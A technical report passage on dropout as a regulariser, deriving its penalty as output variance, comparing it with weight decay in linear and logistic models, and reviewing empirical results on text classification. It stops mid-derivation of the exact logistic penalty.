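# Dropout as a Regulariser: Its Penalty, Its Limits on Capacity, and the Generalisation Gap

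## What dropout does, and what it means for it to regularise

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units or inputs at every training step, and restores all of them when the trained network makes predictions. A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. A large network can reach a loss close to zero and still do badly on new examples, which is called overfitting. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) proposed dropout as a remedy, and *Dropout* (Srivastava,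 Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gave the fuller account that most later work starts from.

Any change to training that aims to reduce overfitting counts as regularisation, so calling dropout a regulariser describes its effect but not how it works.

### One training step

Suppose a layer of three hidden units feeds a single output. On one training example, the units have activations 4, 2 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 0.5, 1 and −1. The full network would output 0.5·4 + 1·2 − 1·1 = 3, but the correct output is 1. The dropout rate p, the probability of switching a unit off, is 0.5. One training step runs as follows.

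1. Draw a mask, which means one independent coin flip per unit. Say the first and third units survive and the second does not.
2. Multiply the surviving activations by 1/(1−p), here 2. The layer now sends out 8, 0 and 2.
3. Compute the output, 0.5·8 + 0 − 1·2 = 2, and the squared loss, (1 − 2)² = 1. The gradient of this loss with respect to the three outgoing weights is 2·(2 − 1)·(8, 0, 2) = (16, 0, 4). With a learning rate of 0.01 the weights become 0.34, 1 and −1.04.
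4. Discard the mask and draw a fresh one for the next example.

The second unit's weights do not change, because a unit that outputs zero does not affect the loss. At test time there is no mask or scaling, so the updated network outputs 0.34·4 + 1·2 − 1.04·1 = 2.32, which is closer to 1 than its original output of 3.

With the factor 1/(1−p), a unit with activation h outputs h/(1−p) with probability 1−p and zero otherwise. Its average output is therefore h, so the next layer receives the same input on average in training as at test time. Hinton and colleagues instead dropped half the units in training and halved the outgoing weights afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent once the learning rate and the initial weights are rescaled to match. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes the current preference for scaling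 during training, known as "inverted" dropout.

In this report, p is always the probability of dropping a unit. Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of *keeping* a unit, and writers still confuse the two conventions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), for example, introduces p as the probability of dropping a neuron but then multiplies the test-time outputs by p, which is correct only when p is one half.

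### Two hypotheses from the inventors

Hinton and colleagues gave two explanations for why dropout works. The better known is that it discourages co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside particular other units that correct its mistakes. Co-adapted units can fit the training data very well but fail on other data. Because dropout may remove the other units at any training step, each unit has to be useful in many different contexts. Srivastava and colleagues, who present this explanation as a hypothesis, compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

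Their most direct evidence comes from two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input), each with 256 hidden units and trained on images of handwritten digits. Without dropout, no single unit seemed to detect anything meaningful. With half the units dropped at each step, the units detected edges, strokes and spots. The two networks had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so the comparison supports a claim about what the units learn but provides little evidence that this difference is "probably the main reason" why dropout lowers test error.

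The other explanation is model averaging. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, and each mask defines a different subnetwork. Averaging the predictions of many models usually beats relying on one of them. On this view, dropout trains an ensemble of subnetworks that share one set of weights, and the full network at test time approximates the ensemble's average. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output (which turns scores into class probabilities), the full network gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions. This isn't guaranteed for deeper networks, so Srivastava and colleagues tested the approximation by sampling subnetworks and averaging their predictions. On the digits task, the average of about 50 subnetworks matched the full network, and averaging more improved on it only by an amount within one standard deviation.

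That makes the full network a good approximation of the average, but it doesn't show that averaging is what prevents overfitting. The ensemble is also unusual, because a network with a thousand units has about 10³⁰¹ subnetworks and training visits almost none of them. Neither hypothesis, as originally stated, gives a number that we could calculate from a network's weights and compare with how much it overfits. Such a calculation has to start with the loss.

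### The dropout objective and the dropout penalty

Write f(x) for the output of the full network on input x, and f(x, b) for its output under the mask b. For n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and weights w, define

- the training loss: L(w) = average over i of loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))
- the dropout objective: D(w) = average over i and over all masks b of loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, b))
- the dropout penalty: R(w) = D(w) − L(w)

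Each dropout step uses the gradient for one random mask, and the average of these gradients over all masks is the gradient of D. Dropout training is therefore stochastic gradient descent on D, which means it repeatedly takes small steps along a noisy estimate of the downhill direction. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) and *Dropout* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) both start from this observation.

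For squared loss the penalty has a simple form. Fix one example, and let m be the average of f(x, b) over masks. Write f(x, b) = m + d, where d is the deviation due to the mask and averages to zero. Then

(y − f(x, b))² = (y − m)² − 2(y − m)d + d².

Now average over masks. The middle term vanishes, because y − m does not depend on the mask and d averages to zero. The last term becomes the variance of the output:

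average of (y − f(x, b))² = (y − m)² + Var(f(x, b)).

If the masked units feed straight into the output through a weighted sum, as in the three-unit layer above, the scaling guarantees m = f(x). The first term is then the ordinary loss, and **the averaged loss equals the ordinary loss plus the variance of the output under the masks**. Hinton and colleagues stated part of this result in 2012, when they remarked that the full network's squared error is always lower than the average squared error of the subnetworks, provided the subnetworks disagree. The difference between these two errors is the variance.

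The variance is easy to work out. A scaled mask entry equals 1/(1−p) with probability 1−p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1−p)/(1−p)² = p/(1−p). Call this number λ. It is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2, 1 at a rate of 0.5, and 9 at a rate of 0.9. Since the coin flips are independent, the variances of the separate contributions add up. With activations hⱼ and outgoing weights uⱼ,

Var(f(x, b)) = λ · Σⱼ (uⱼhⱼ)².

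Suppose a single unit has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and 3. The inputs contribute 2 and 3, so the output without dropout is 5. Let the target be 4 and the dropout rate 0.2, which makes the scaling factor 1.25.

| Inputs kept | Probability | Output | Squared error | Probability × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.64 | 6.25 | 5.0625 | 3.24 |
| first only | 0.16 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| second only | 0.16 | 3.75 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
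| neither | 0.04 | 0 | 16 | 0.64 |

The last column sums to 4.25. The identity also gives 4.25, the sum of the ordinary loss, (4 − 5)² = 1, and 0.25·(2² + 3²) = 3.25.

The target entered only through the ordinary loss, so changing it from 4 to 400 leaves the penalty at 3.25. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) prove in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that the penalty does not depend on the labels in logistic regression either. The penalty also depends on how the contributions divide up the output. An output of 5 that comes entirely from one input has a penalty of 0.25·25 = 6.25, while two equal contributions of 2.5 have a penalty of 3.125. This begins to connect the co-adaptation hypothesis to something calculable, since the penalty is lower when no single input produces the whole output.

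The condition m = f(x) fails as soon as a nonlinear function sits between the mask and the output, which causes much of the difficulty in analysing dropout in deep networks. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −1 to a ReLU unit, which passes positive sums through and replaces negative ones with zero. Without dropout, the unit outputs 0. At a dropout rate of 0.5, it outputs 2 when only the first input survives and 0 under the other three masks, so m is 0.5. The averaged loss is still (y − m)² plus a variance, but (y − m)² is no longer the ordinary loss, so the penalty also includes the difference between the two.

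### Weight decay, the standard of comparison

Analysts usually compare the dropout penalty with L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss L(w). Training then minimises L(w) + (α/2)·Σⱼwⱼ², where α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds αw to the gradient, so each step of size η multiplies every weight by 1 − ηα before making the usual correction, which is why L2 regularisation is also called weight decay. In linear regression it is called ridge regression and has a closed-form solution. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives this solution, up to notation, as w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the training inputs and the loss is half the summed squared error. Setting α to zero gives ordinary least squares, and raising α pulls the solution towards zero.

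Weight decay penalises a weight of a given size by the same amount whatever the data. In the two-input example, dropout's penalty was λ(x₁²w₁² + x₂²w₂²), so the penalty on each weight also depends on the size of its input.

### Why a limit on capacity limits the gap

A penalty changes the training loss, but the purpose of regularisation is to do well on data outside the training set. The population loss is the average loss over all the examples the data source could produce, and in practice it is estimated on a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. For a dropout network, both losses should be measured on the full network without masks. If the training loss is measured with masks, it includes the penalty (4.25 instead of 1 in the table's example) and the gap looks smaller than it is.

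The law of large numbers keeps the generalisation gap small for a function chosen before anyone sees the data, but training chooses its function afterwards and may pick one that fits the sample by luck. A guarantee therefore has to cover every function that training might have picked, and the richer this class is, the more likely it is that some member fits by luck. This richness is called capacity. Rademacher complexity is one way to measure it. We attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each of the n training inputs, find the function in the class F that agrees best with the signs, and average this best agreement over the random signs.

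Rad(F) = average over σ of the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

A class with only one function scores 0, since random signs cancel on average. A class with two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, scores 1/2 on two examples and about 0.08 on a hundred. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the sample scores 1 at any sample size.

Arora and colleagues quote the standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class satisfies

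population loss ≤ training loss + 2·Rad + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where Rad is the complexity of the class of losses, averaged over samples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.012, so the complexity term decides whether the bound is any use.

The random signs come from comparing the training set with an imagined second one, drawn afresh from the same source, whose average loss stands in for the population loss. The gap is then a sum of differences, each between the loss on a new example and the loss on an old one. Because the two examples in each pair come from the same source, swapping them changes nothing on average but flips the sign of their difference, so we can put a random sign on every difference. Separating the old examples from the new leaves two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor of 2. The square-root term accounts for the chance of an unlucky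 sample.

This theorem is hard to apply to large neural networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true training labels with random ones and found that standard architectures still fitted them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) concludes that Rademacher complexity seems hard to use for deep learning, because a class that fits random labels has close to the maximum complexity. To get around this, one would have to show that training stays inside a much smaller class than the set of all weight settings, and a penalty is a natural candidate for defining that class. The 2016 experiments also led to the conclusion that explicit regularisation, including dropout, is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. This is a reason not to rely on dropout to explain why networks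 generalise at all, but dropout could still shrink the gap of a given network.

A smaller gap does not guarantee better predictions. Test loss is training loss plus the gap, and a network that gives the same answer for every input has almost no gap but predicts poorly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that lower complexity tightens the bound on test performance for *fixed* training performance, but dropout does not hold training performance fixed. Arora and colleagues trained a model with 70 factors to predict film ratings in the MovieLens dataset. As they raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4, the gap kept shrinking and the training error kept growing. The root mean squared test error went from 0.790 to 0.777 to 0.776, then rose to 0.783.

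### Three questions, and the word "implicit"

The literature on dropout often runs together three questions that need separate answers.

Algebra is enough to determine what function training minimises, and the identity above gives that function for squared loss with one masked layer below a linear output.

Any minimiser of D has a penalty no larger than the average of y², because setting all the weights to zero gives no penalty and a training loss equal to that average. Since λ multiplies the whole penalty, a higher dropout rate forces Σⱼ(uⱼhⱼ)², averaged over the training examples, to be smaller. But bounding the penalty need not limit the quantities that familiar capacity bounds rely on. Arora and colleagues construct a ReLU unit and a data distribution for which the penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is at most 1 while the weight vector is arbitrarily long, so proving a theorem about capacity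 takes further work and further assumptions.

Training takes a finite number of noisy steps, so it may not reach a minimum of the objective D, and two procedures with the same D can end at different weights. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, find that the noise in the updates has a regularising effect of its own. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) follows the weights of wide networks through training. A proof that D has well-behaved minima does not describe the effect of this noise or how the weights change during training.

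The terminology also differs between papers. Mianjy and colleagues call the penalty the "implicit bias" of dropout. Wei and colleagues call the same quantity *explicit* regularisation because it is part of the objective, and keep "implicit" for effects of the algorithm that leave the objective unchanged. Rudoler and colleagues follow an older usage that is still current, listing dropout with early stopping as implicit and weight decay as explicit, presumably because people don't usually write the dropout term into the loss by hand. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) does write it in, for Transformers. From here on, this report follows Wei and colleagues. "Dropout penalty" means D − L, whatever a given paper calls it, and "implicit regularisation" means only the effect of the random fluctuation of the dropout gradient around its average.

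## Dropout as an adaptive L2 penalty in linear and logistic models

For squared loss and a linear output, the dropout penalty is the variance of the output under the masks. This result does not cover the loss that most classifiers train on, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. In 2013 Wager and colleagues derived the corresponding penalty for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. They drop input features rather than hidden units, so there is only one layer of weights to analyse.

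### The penalty in a generalised linear model

A generalised linear model first computes a score z = x·β, the sum of the features x times their weights β. It then turns the score into a probability for each possible label y:

P(y | x) = h(y) · exp(y·z − A(z)).

The factor h(y) does not involve the weights. The function A, called the log-partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one, and the choice of A determines the model. Linear regression with noise of variance one has A(z) = z²/2, logistic regression with labels 0 and 1 has A(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), and Poisson regression, a model for counts, has A(z) = eᶻ. In every case A is convex, so it curves upwards. Its first derivative A′(z) is the label's mean under the model, and its second derivative A″(z) is the label's variance.

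The loss on one example is −ln h(y) − y·z + A(z). Dropout replaces x with its masked and rescaled version x̃, so the noised score x̃·β averages to z. Averaging the loss over masks leaves the first term alone. It leaves the second alone too, because y multiplies a score whose average has not changed. Only the third term moves. The dropout penalty is therefore

R(β) = Σᵢ [average over masks of A(x̃ᵢ·β) − A(xᵢ·β)].

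Wager and colleagues sum the loss over the training examples instead of averaging it, which multiplies the loss and the penalty by n and does not change the minimiser.

The label y cancels from the formula because it multiplies a score that is linear in the masked features. If there were a ReLU layer between the mask and the score, a term containing y would remain.

The penalty is also never negative, because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). In a logistic model where a single feature contributes 1 to the score and p = 0.5, the noised score is 0 or 2. A(0) is 0.693 and A(2) is 2.127, which average to 1.410, while A(1) is 1.313, so the penalty is 0.097.

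In practice, people switch the masks off for prediction and use the clean features, whereas matching training would mean picking the label with the lowest loss averaged over masks. In a generalised linear model, both rules pick the same label, because the dropout penalty adds the same amount to the loss of every label.

### The quadratic approximation

An example with k non-zero features has 2ᵏ masks, and the exact penalty for logistic regression has no closed form, as van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, point out. They derive upper bounds to use in its place. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, replace the sampling of masks with a Gaussian approximation. Wager and colleagues expand A around the clean score:

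A(x̃·β) ≈ A(z) + A′(z)·(x̃·β − z) + ½A″(z)·(x̃·β − z)².

Averaged over masks, the middle term vanishes and the squared deviation becomes the variance of the noised score, which is λ Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ². The result is

**R(β) ≈ ½ λ Σᵢ A″(xᵢ·β) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² βⱼ².**

Equation (9) in the paper by Wager and colleagues, which states the variance, has a stray factor of ½ in both the conference version and the preprint. The penalty formula that follows it is correct. The one-feature example confirms that the ½ doesn't belong in the variance, since a score that is 0 or 2 with equal probability has variance 1, which is λ·1² at p = 0.5.

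For each example the approximate penalty multiplies two variances. One is the variance of the label under the model, which is large when the model is unsure. The other measures how much the score moves when features disappear. The approximation can be checked by hand in small logistic cases at p = 0.5, with π for the predicted probability that the label is 1:

| Contributions to the score | π | Exact penalty | Approximation |
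|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.217 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.329 | 0.141 |

Wager and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the noised score a Gaussian distribution. The approximation was generally very accurate, but somewhat too high near π = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. They also tracked the exact and approximate penalties while training a classifier to separate posts from two newsgroups, with 1,000 examples and about 22,000 features. The two stayed close for most of training and separated slightly as the predictions became very confident. Models fitted with the approximation performed much like models fitted with real dropout. The approximate penalty is not convex, but local minima caused the optimiser no serious trouble. The last row of the table shows that the approximation can fail badly when weights are large.

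### Linear regression: ridge on normalised columns

In linear regression A″ equals 1 everywhere and all higher derivatives are zero, so the approximation is exact:

R(β) = ½ λ Σⱼ βⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ².

The extra ½, compared with the penalty for plain squared loss, appears because the loss here is half the squared error. The minimiser is

β = (XᵀX + λ·diag(XᵀX))⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where diag keeps the diagonal of a matrix and sets everything else to zero. Ridge regression adds the same number α to every diagonal entry of XᵀX. Dropout multiplies every diagonal entry by 1 + λ, which equals 1/(1−p). (Van der Maaten and colleagues print this solution with p(1−p) in place of p/(1−p), which would make the multiplier at p = 0.5 equal to 1.25 instead of 2. Their own table of variances has the right value.)

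Dividing each column of X by its length, the square root of Σᵢxᵢⱼ², turns the dropout penalty into an ordinary ridge penalty with α = λ. The dropout penalty therefore doesn't depend on the units in which features are measured. Converting a feature from metres to centimetres multiplies its column by 100 and divides its weight by 100, which leaves the dropout penalty unchanged but makes the ridge penalty on the raw data 10,000 times smaller for that weight.

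In linear regression, the dropout objective reproduces a standard practice. Statisticians routinely normalise columns before they apply a ridge penalty, and the widely used package glmnet does so by default. This equivalence does not show whether gradient steps with random masks reach the ridge solution.

### Earlier results on noisy inputs

Input noise was known to act as a penalty before dropout was introduced. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) added a small random vector of variance η² to the inputs of a general, possibly nonlinear, network and expanded the squared error to second order, which produced two extra terms. The first is the squared derivative of the network's output with respect to each input, and the second is the output's second derivative multiplied by the residual, the difference between output and target. Webb had obtained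 the same expression in 1993. The residual term can be negative without limit, which makes the expression dangerous to minimise directly.

Bishop showed that the residual term can be ignored when the noise is small. At the minimum, the network's output for each input is, to leading order, the average of the targets for that input, so the residuals cancel on average. This leaves a penalty of ½η² times the squared first derivatives, which is a Tikhonov penalty, meaning one that acts on the derivatives of the fitted function. In a linear model, the derivative with respect to an input is that input's weight, so the penalty is weight decay. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) makes the same simplification but assumes that the model fits every training point almost exactly, which is stricter than Bishop's condition that the average residual at each input is small.

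For classification loss Bishop obtained the squared derivative divided by y(1−y), where y is the output probability. In logistic regression the derivative of π with respect to feature j is π(1−π)βⱼ, so this becomes π(1−π)βⱼ². Summed over features and examples, with noise variance σ², it gives exactly the penalty that Wager and colleagues derive for additive Gaussian noise:

½ σ² · Σⱼβⱼ² · Σᵢ πᵢ(1−πᵢ).

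In this special case, the two label-dependent terms in Bishop's expansion cancel for every label and every setting of the weights, so the argument does not need to assume that the error is at its minimum.

### Rare features and confident predictions

Dropout in logistic regression also has A″ = π(1−π), but the factor enters differently:

R(β) ≈ ½ λ Σⱼ βⱼ² Σᵢ πᵢ(1−πᵢ) xᵢⱼ².

With additive noise, the model's total uncertainty across all examples scales the penalty on every weight equally. With dropout, an example adds to the penalty on a weight only if that weight's feature is present in the example. The factor π(1−π) falls from 0.25 at π = 0.5 to 0.0475 at π = 0.95, so examples with confident predictions add little.

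Suppose there are 100 training examples and p = 0.5, which makes λ equal to 1. A rare feature has x² = 25 in four examples and is zero in the other 96. The model is confident on those four, with π = 0.95. A common feature has x² = 1 in all 100 examples, and the model is undecided, with π = 0.5, on the 96 where the rare feature is absent. The coefficients on β² are

- rare feature: ½ · 4 · 0.0475 · 25 ≈ 2.4
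- common feature: ½ · (96 · 0.25 + 4 · 0.0475) ≈ 12.1.

The squares in each column sum to 100, so the difference has nothing to do with scale, and no other penalty considered so far separates the two features:

| Penalty | Coefficient, rare feature | Coefficient, common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay with α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dropout in linear regression | 50 | 50 |
| Additive noise in logistic regression, σ² = 1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
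| Dropout in logistic regression | 2.4 | 12.1 |

For the same penalty, the rare feature can carry a weight about 2.3 times as large. Rarity alone does not produce this advantage. If the model were also undecided on the four examples that contain the rare feature, the two coefficients would be equal, at ½ · 4 · 0.25 · 25 = 12.5 for the rare feature and ½ · 100 · 0.25 = 12.5 for the common one. Rarity helps because a feature that is usually absent can be absent from all the examples on which the model is unsure.

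Wager and colleagues note in a footnote that, among rare features that separate the classes, dropout favours only those that are "positively co-adapted with other features", so that the model is confident whenever the feature is present. As with squared loss, the penalty is lower when several features share the score. A prediction of π = 0.95 needs a score of about 2.94. If one feature supplies all of it, the sum of squared contributions is 8.7. If ten features supply equal shares, the sum is 0.87, and the penalty on that example is a tenth as large.

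This is compatible with the hypothesis that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation, because Hinton and colleagues were worried about units that correct each other's mistakes, not units that agree. If contributions of 5 and −2.06 produce a score of 2.94, their sum of squares is about 29, more than three times that of a single feature producing the same score. The penalty is therefore large for features that offset one another and small for features that agree.

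The approximate penalty does not depend on the labels, so a confident prediction can lower it even when the prediction is wrong. Only the ordinary loss discourages confident mistakes.

### The Fisher-information reading

The coefficient on βⱼ² has a second interpretation. Differentiating the training loss twice with respect to βⱼ gives Σᵢ A″(xᵢ·β)xᵢⱼ², which is the penalty's coefficient apart from the factor ½λ. **Dropout penalises each weight in proportion to how sharply the training loss curves along that weight.**

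This curvature, averaged over examples and evaluated at the weights that infinite data would give, estimates the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter. The more steeply the loss rises on either side of a weight's best value, the more precisely the data determine that weight. Wager and colleagues therefore describe dropout as weight decay applied after dividing each feature by the square root of its Fisher information. In practice the curvature is computed at the current weights, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on them. The penalty also uses only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, so it does not account for correlations between features.

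A one-weight calculation shows how dropout's penalty differs from weight decay. If the loss near its minimum b is ½h(β−b)², with fixed curvature h, weight decay moves the solution to bh/(h+α). Dropout adds ½λhβ², so h cancels and the solution is b/(1+λ) = (1−p)b. In the example, the curvature is 4.75 for the rare feature and 24.19 for the common one. Weight decay with α = 12 keeps 28 per cent of the rare feature's weight and 67 per cent of the common one's, while dropout at p = 0.5 keeps half of each.

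Weight decay therefore shrinks a weight most when the data provide the least information about it. This is sensible if rare features are mostly noise, but harmful if they carry real information. The case for dropout over weight decay in these models assumes that rare features are often informative.

### A simulation built to suit dropout

Wager and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data designed to have this structure. Of the 1,050 features, the first 50 carry all the signal and form five groups of ten. In a fifth of the examples, one group is active and its ten features take random values with a shared sign. In the other examples, all 50 are zero. The remaining 1,000 features are noise and are present in every example. Each informative feature is active 4 per cent of the time, and all feature columns have the same expected size, so normalisation cannot explain any difference.

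The results are averages over 100 runs with 75 training examples each, and both methods were tuned to roughly their best settings (a dropout rate of 0.9 and a weight-decay strength of 32). On test examples that contained a signal, dropout was right 73 per cent of the time and weight decay 66 per cent. Over all test examples the figures were 55 and 53 per cent, with a sampling error of at most one percentage point. The overall figures are low because four fifths of the test examples have effectively random labels. A classifier that knew the true weights would be right on about 87 per cent of the examples with signal, so dropout closed roughly a third of the gap between weight decay and that classifier.

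The simulation confirms that the mechanism works when the informative features are rare, appear together and agree, which are also the conditions given in the footnote. How often real data meet these conditions has to be measured.

### Text classification in 2013

Document classification is a natural use for dropout, because most words are absent from most documents and a few rare words may determine the topic. Van der Maaten and colleagues add that deleting words imitates real variation, since an author might have used a synonym. Blanchet and Kang (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, give a worst-case version of this idea for generalised linear models. If an adversary may corrupt the features with a certain kind of multiplicative noise, the most damaging choice is to delete features independently, and dropout training is the best response. *Altitude Training*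 (2014) gives conditions under which dropout improves on a standard generalisation bound.

Wager and colleagues compared logistic regression with weight decay, with dropout, and with dropout plus additional unlabelled documents on six document-classification datasets. They split each dataset into equal parts for training, testing and unlabelled data. The table gives the test accuracy with weight decay in per cent, the percentage points added by dropout, and the further change from using the unlabelled documents.

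| Dataset | Weight decay | Gain from dropout | Further change from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 88.96 | +1.89 | +0.63 |
| RT | 73.49 | +1.69 | +1.38 |
| IMDB-2k | 80.63 | +0.60 | −0.90 |
| XGraph | 83.10 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| BbCrypt | 97.28 | +1.21 | +0.75 |
| IMDB | 87.14 | +1.56 | +0.51 |

Dropout beat weight decay on all six, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The dropout models were trained on the quadratic penalty directly, without random masks, so there was no update noise and the penalty must account for the whole improvement. The table reports test accuracy but not training loss, so it does not measure the generalisation gap.

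Later in 2013, *Feature Noising for Log-linear Structured Prediction*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, extended the penalty to problems with many classes and to labelling word sequences. On five classification datasets, the gain over weight decay ranged from nothing to 1.2 points. It was largest on a 20-class newsgroup task and smallest on tasks where accuracy was already above 92 per cent. On a two-class newsgroup task with 1,427 documents and 22,178 features, no strength of weight decay tried across eight orders of magnitude performed nearly as well as dropout. Adding weight decay to dropout did not help either.

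Dropout's gain was sometimes small even when features were sparse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, dropout raised the test F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 85.82 to 87.42. On a part-of-speech tagging task with extremely sparse features, it raised scores by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Weight decay had not improved scores on that task, and Wang and colleagues took it as a case where regularisation matters less overall.

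### Estimating the penalty from unlabelled data

Since the penalty does not depend on labels, unlabelled examples can help to estimate it. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, Wager and colleagues replace R(β) with

n/(n + c·m) · (R(β) + c·R_unlabelled(β)),

where c between 0 and 1 discounts the unlabelled data and the leading factor keeps the overall strength comparable. Cross-validation favoured values of c from 0.1 to 0.4. Because the approximate penalty is smaller when predictions are confident, this pushes the model towards weights that give confident predictions on the unlabelled documents as well. The approach works to the extent that the classes are well separated in the unlabelled data.

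Adding unlabelled data raised accuracy on five of the six datasets in the table. On IMDB-2k it lowered accuracy from 81.23% to 80.33%, below weight decay, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. In the follow-up by Wang and colleagues, unlabelled data helped on four of five datasets but lowered accuracy on the fifth, R21578, from 91.24% to 90.30%, again below weight decay.

The strongest result came from the full IMDB collection of film reviews, which has 25,000 labelled training reviews, 25,000 test reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. With single words and word pairs as features, dropout reached 91.31 per cent accuracy, and adding the unlabelled reviews raised this to 91.98, the best published result on that dataset in 2013. The previous best was 91.22. Wager and colleagues report on their conference poster that ordinary logistic regression scores 90.13 on the same features,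 so dropout added about 1.2 points and the unlabelled reviews another 0.7.

### The link to AdaGrad

AdaGrad is an optimisation method that gives each weight its own step size, which is larger for weights whose gradients have been small or infrequent. Wager and colleagues connect it to dropout by changing the penalty in a gradient update. An ordinary gradient step, β ← β − ηg, exactly minimises a linear approximation to the loss plus (1/2η) times the squared distance from the current weights, which limits the size of the step. Replacing the squared distance term with the quadratic dropout penalty, centred on the current weights, gives a step of gⱼ/Hⱼ for weight j, where Hⱼ is the curvature summed over the examples seen so far.

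AdaGrad divides gⱼ by the square root of Gⱼ, the sum of the squared past gradients. At the true weights of a generalised linear model, the average squared gradient and the average curvature both equal the Fisher information, so as training converges, G and H estimate the same quantity.

AdaGrad divides by the square root of Gⱼ, while the dropout version divides by Hⱼ itself. Both quantities grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so AdaGrad's step sizes shrink like 1/√t and the dropout version's like 1/t. For the same gradient in the 100-example illustration, the rare feature's steps would be about five times as large as the common one's under the dropout version, against 2.3 times under AdaGrad. Unlike the dropout penalty, the penalty in the update measures distance from the current weights rather than from zero, so it affects the path of training without pulling the weights towards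 smaller values. The connection gives reason to expect both methods to learn rare features quickly, but it does not make AdaGrad a substitute for the dropout penalty.

### Models with more or less noise than expected

Logistic and Poisson models tie the variance of the label to its mean. Real counts often vary more than this allows (overdispersion) and occasionally less (underdispersion). *Dropout Regularization in Extended Generalized Linear Models based on Double Exponential Families* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Kock and colleagues, 2023) analyses dropout in models with a second set of weights for the dispersion. Each example gets a parameter γᵢ, and the variance of its label is approximately A″/γᵢ, so γᵢ below 1 means overdispersion.

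If dropout applies only to the features that predict the mean, the derivation goes through almost unchanged:

R(β) ≈ ½ λ Σᵢ γᵢ A″(xᵢ·β) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² βⱼ².

An example with γᵢ = 0.5 adds half as much penalty as it otherwise would. This fits the Fisher-information interpretation, because a noisier observation carries less information about the weights.

Dropping the features that predict the dispersion is more complicated, because the model sets the logarithm of γᵢ to a weighted sum of those features. Masks don't change the average of the logarithm, but they raise the average of γᵢ because the exponential function is convex. The larger γᵢ multiplies the misfit between the label and the prediction, so the effect of dropout now depends on the labels. The larger γᵢ also strengthens the penalty on the weights for the mean. Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues conclude that dropout still favours rare but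 important features, now in both the mean and dispersion parts of the model, and favours overdispersion over underdispersion.

They tested this by fitting curves built from many narrow bumps, each of which is non-zero on only a small interval and so behaves like a rare feature. They compared dropout with maximum likelihood plus an explicit roughness penalty. Both methods estimated the mean well but differed in how well they estimated the dispersion. When the true dispersion was flat except for a few sharp changes, with overdispersion only, dropout did better on Gaussian data at every sample size, from 250 to 1,000. Its advantage was smaller for count data, and dropout with Gaussian noise did poorly on Poisson data at the largest sample size. When the dispersion changed slowly, so that no small set of rare features could describe it, dropout was slightly worse for every distribution and sample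 size.

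## Where the dropout penalty and weight decay differ

Under the quadratic approximation, dropout resembles weight decay with a strength that adapts to the data, but the approximation can be very inaccurate when weights are large. Helmbold and Long (2015) therefore studied the exact penalty for logistic regression in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, and found behaviour that no form of weight decay shows.

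### One feature: the penalty has a ceiling

With labels of +1 and −1 and a score s, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). This equals G(s) − ys/2, where

G(s) = ln(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)).

The label term cancels as before, so the penalty on one example is the average of G over the masked scores, minus G at the clean score. The graph of G is a V with a rounded bottom. G is almost |s|/2 when |s| is large, and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at a score of 0.

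Suppose the example has a single feature with value 1 and weight w, and p = 0.5. The masked score is 0 or 2w with equal probability, so

R(w) = ½·ln 2 + ½·G(2w) − G(w).

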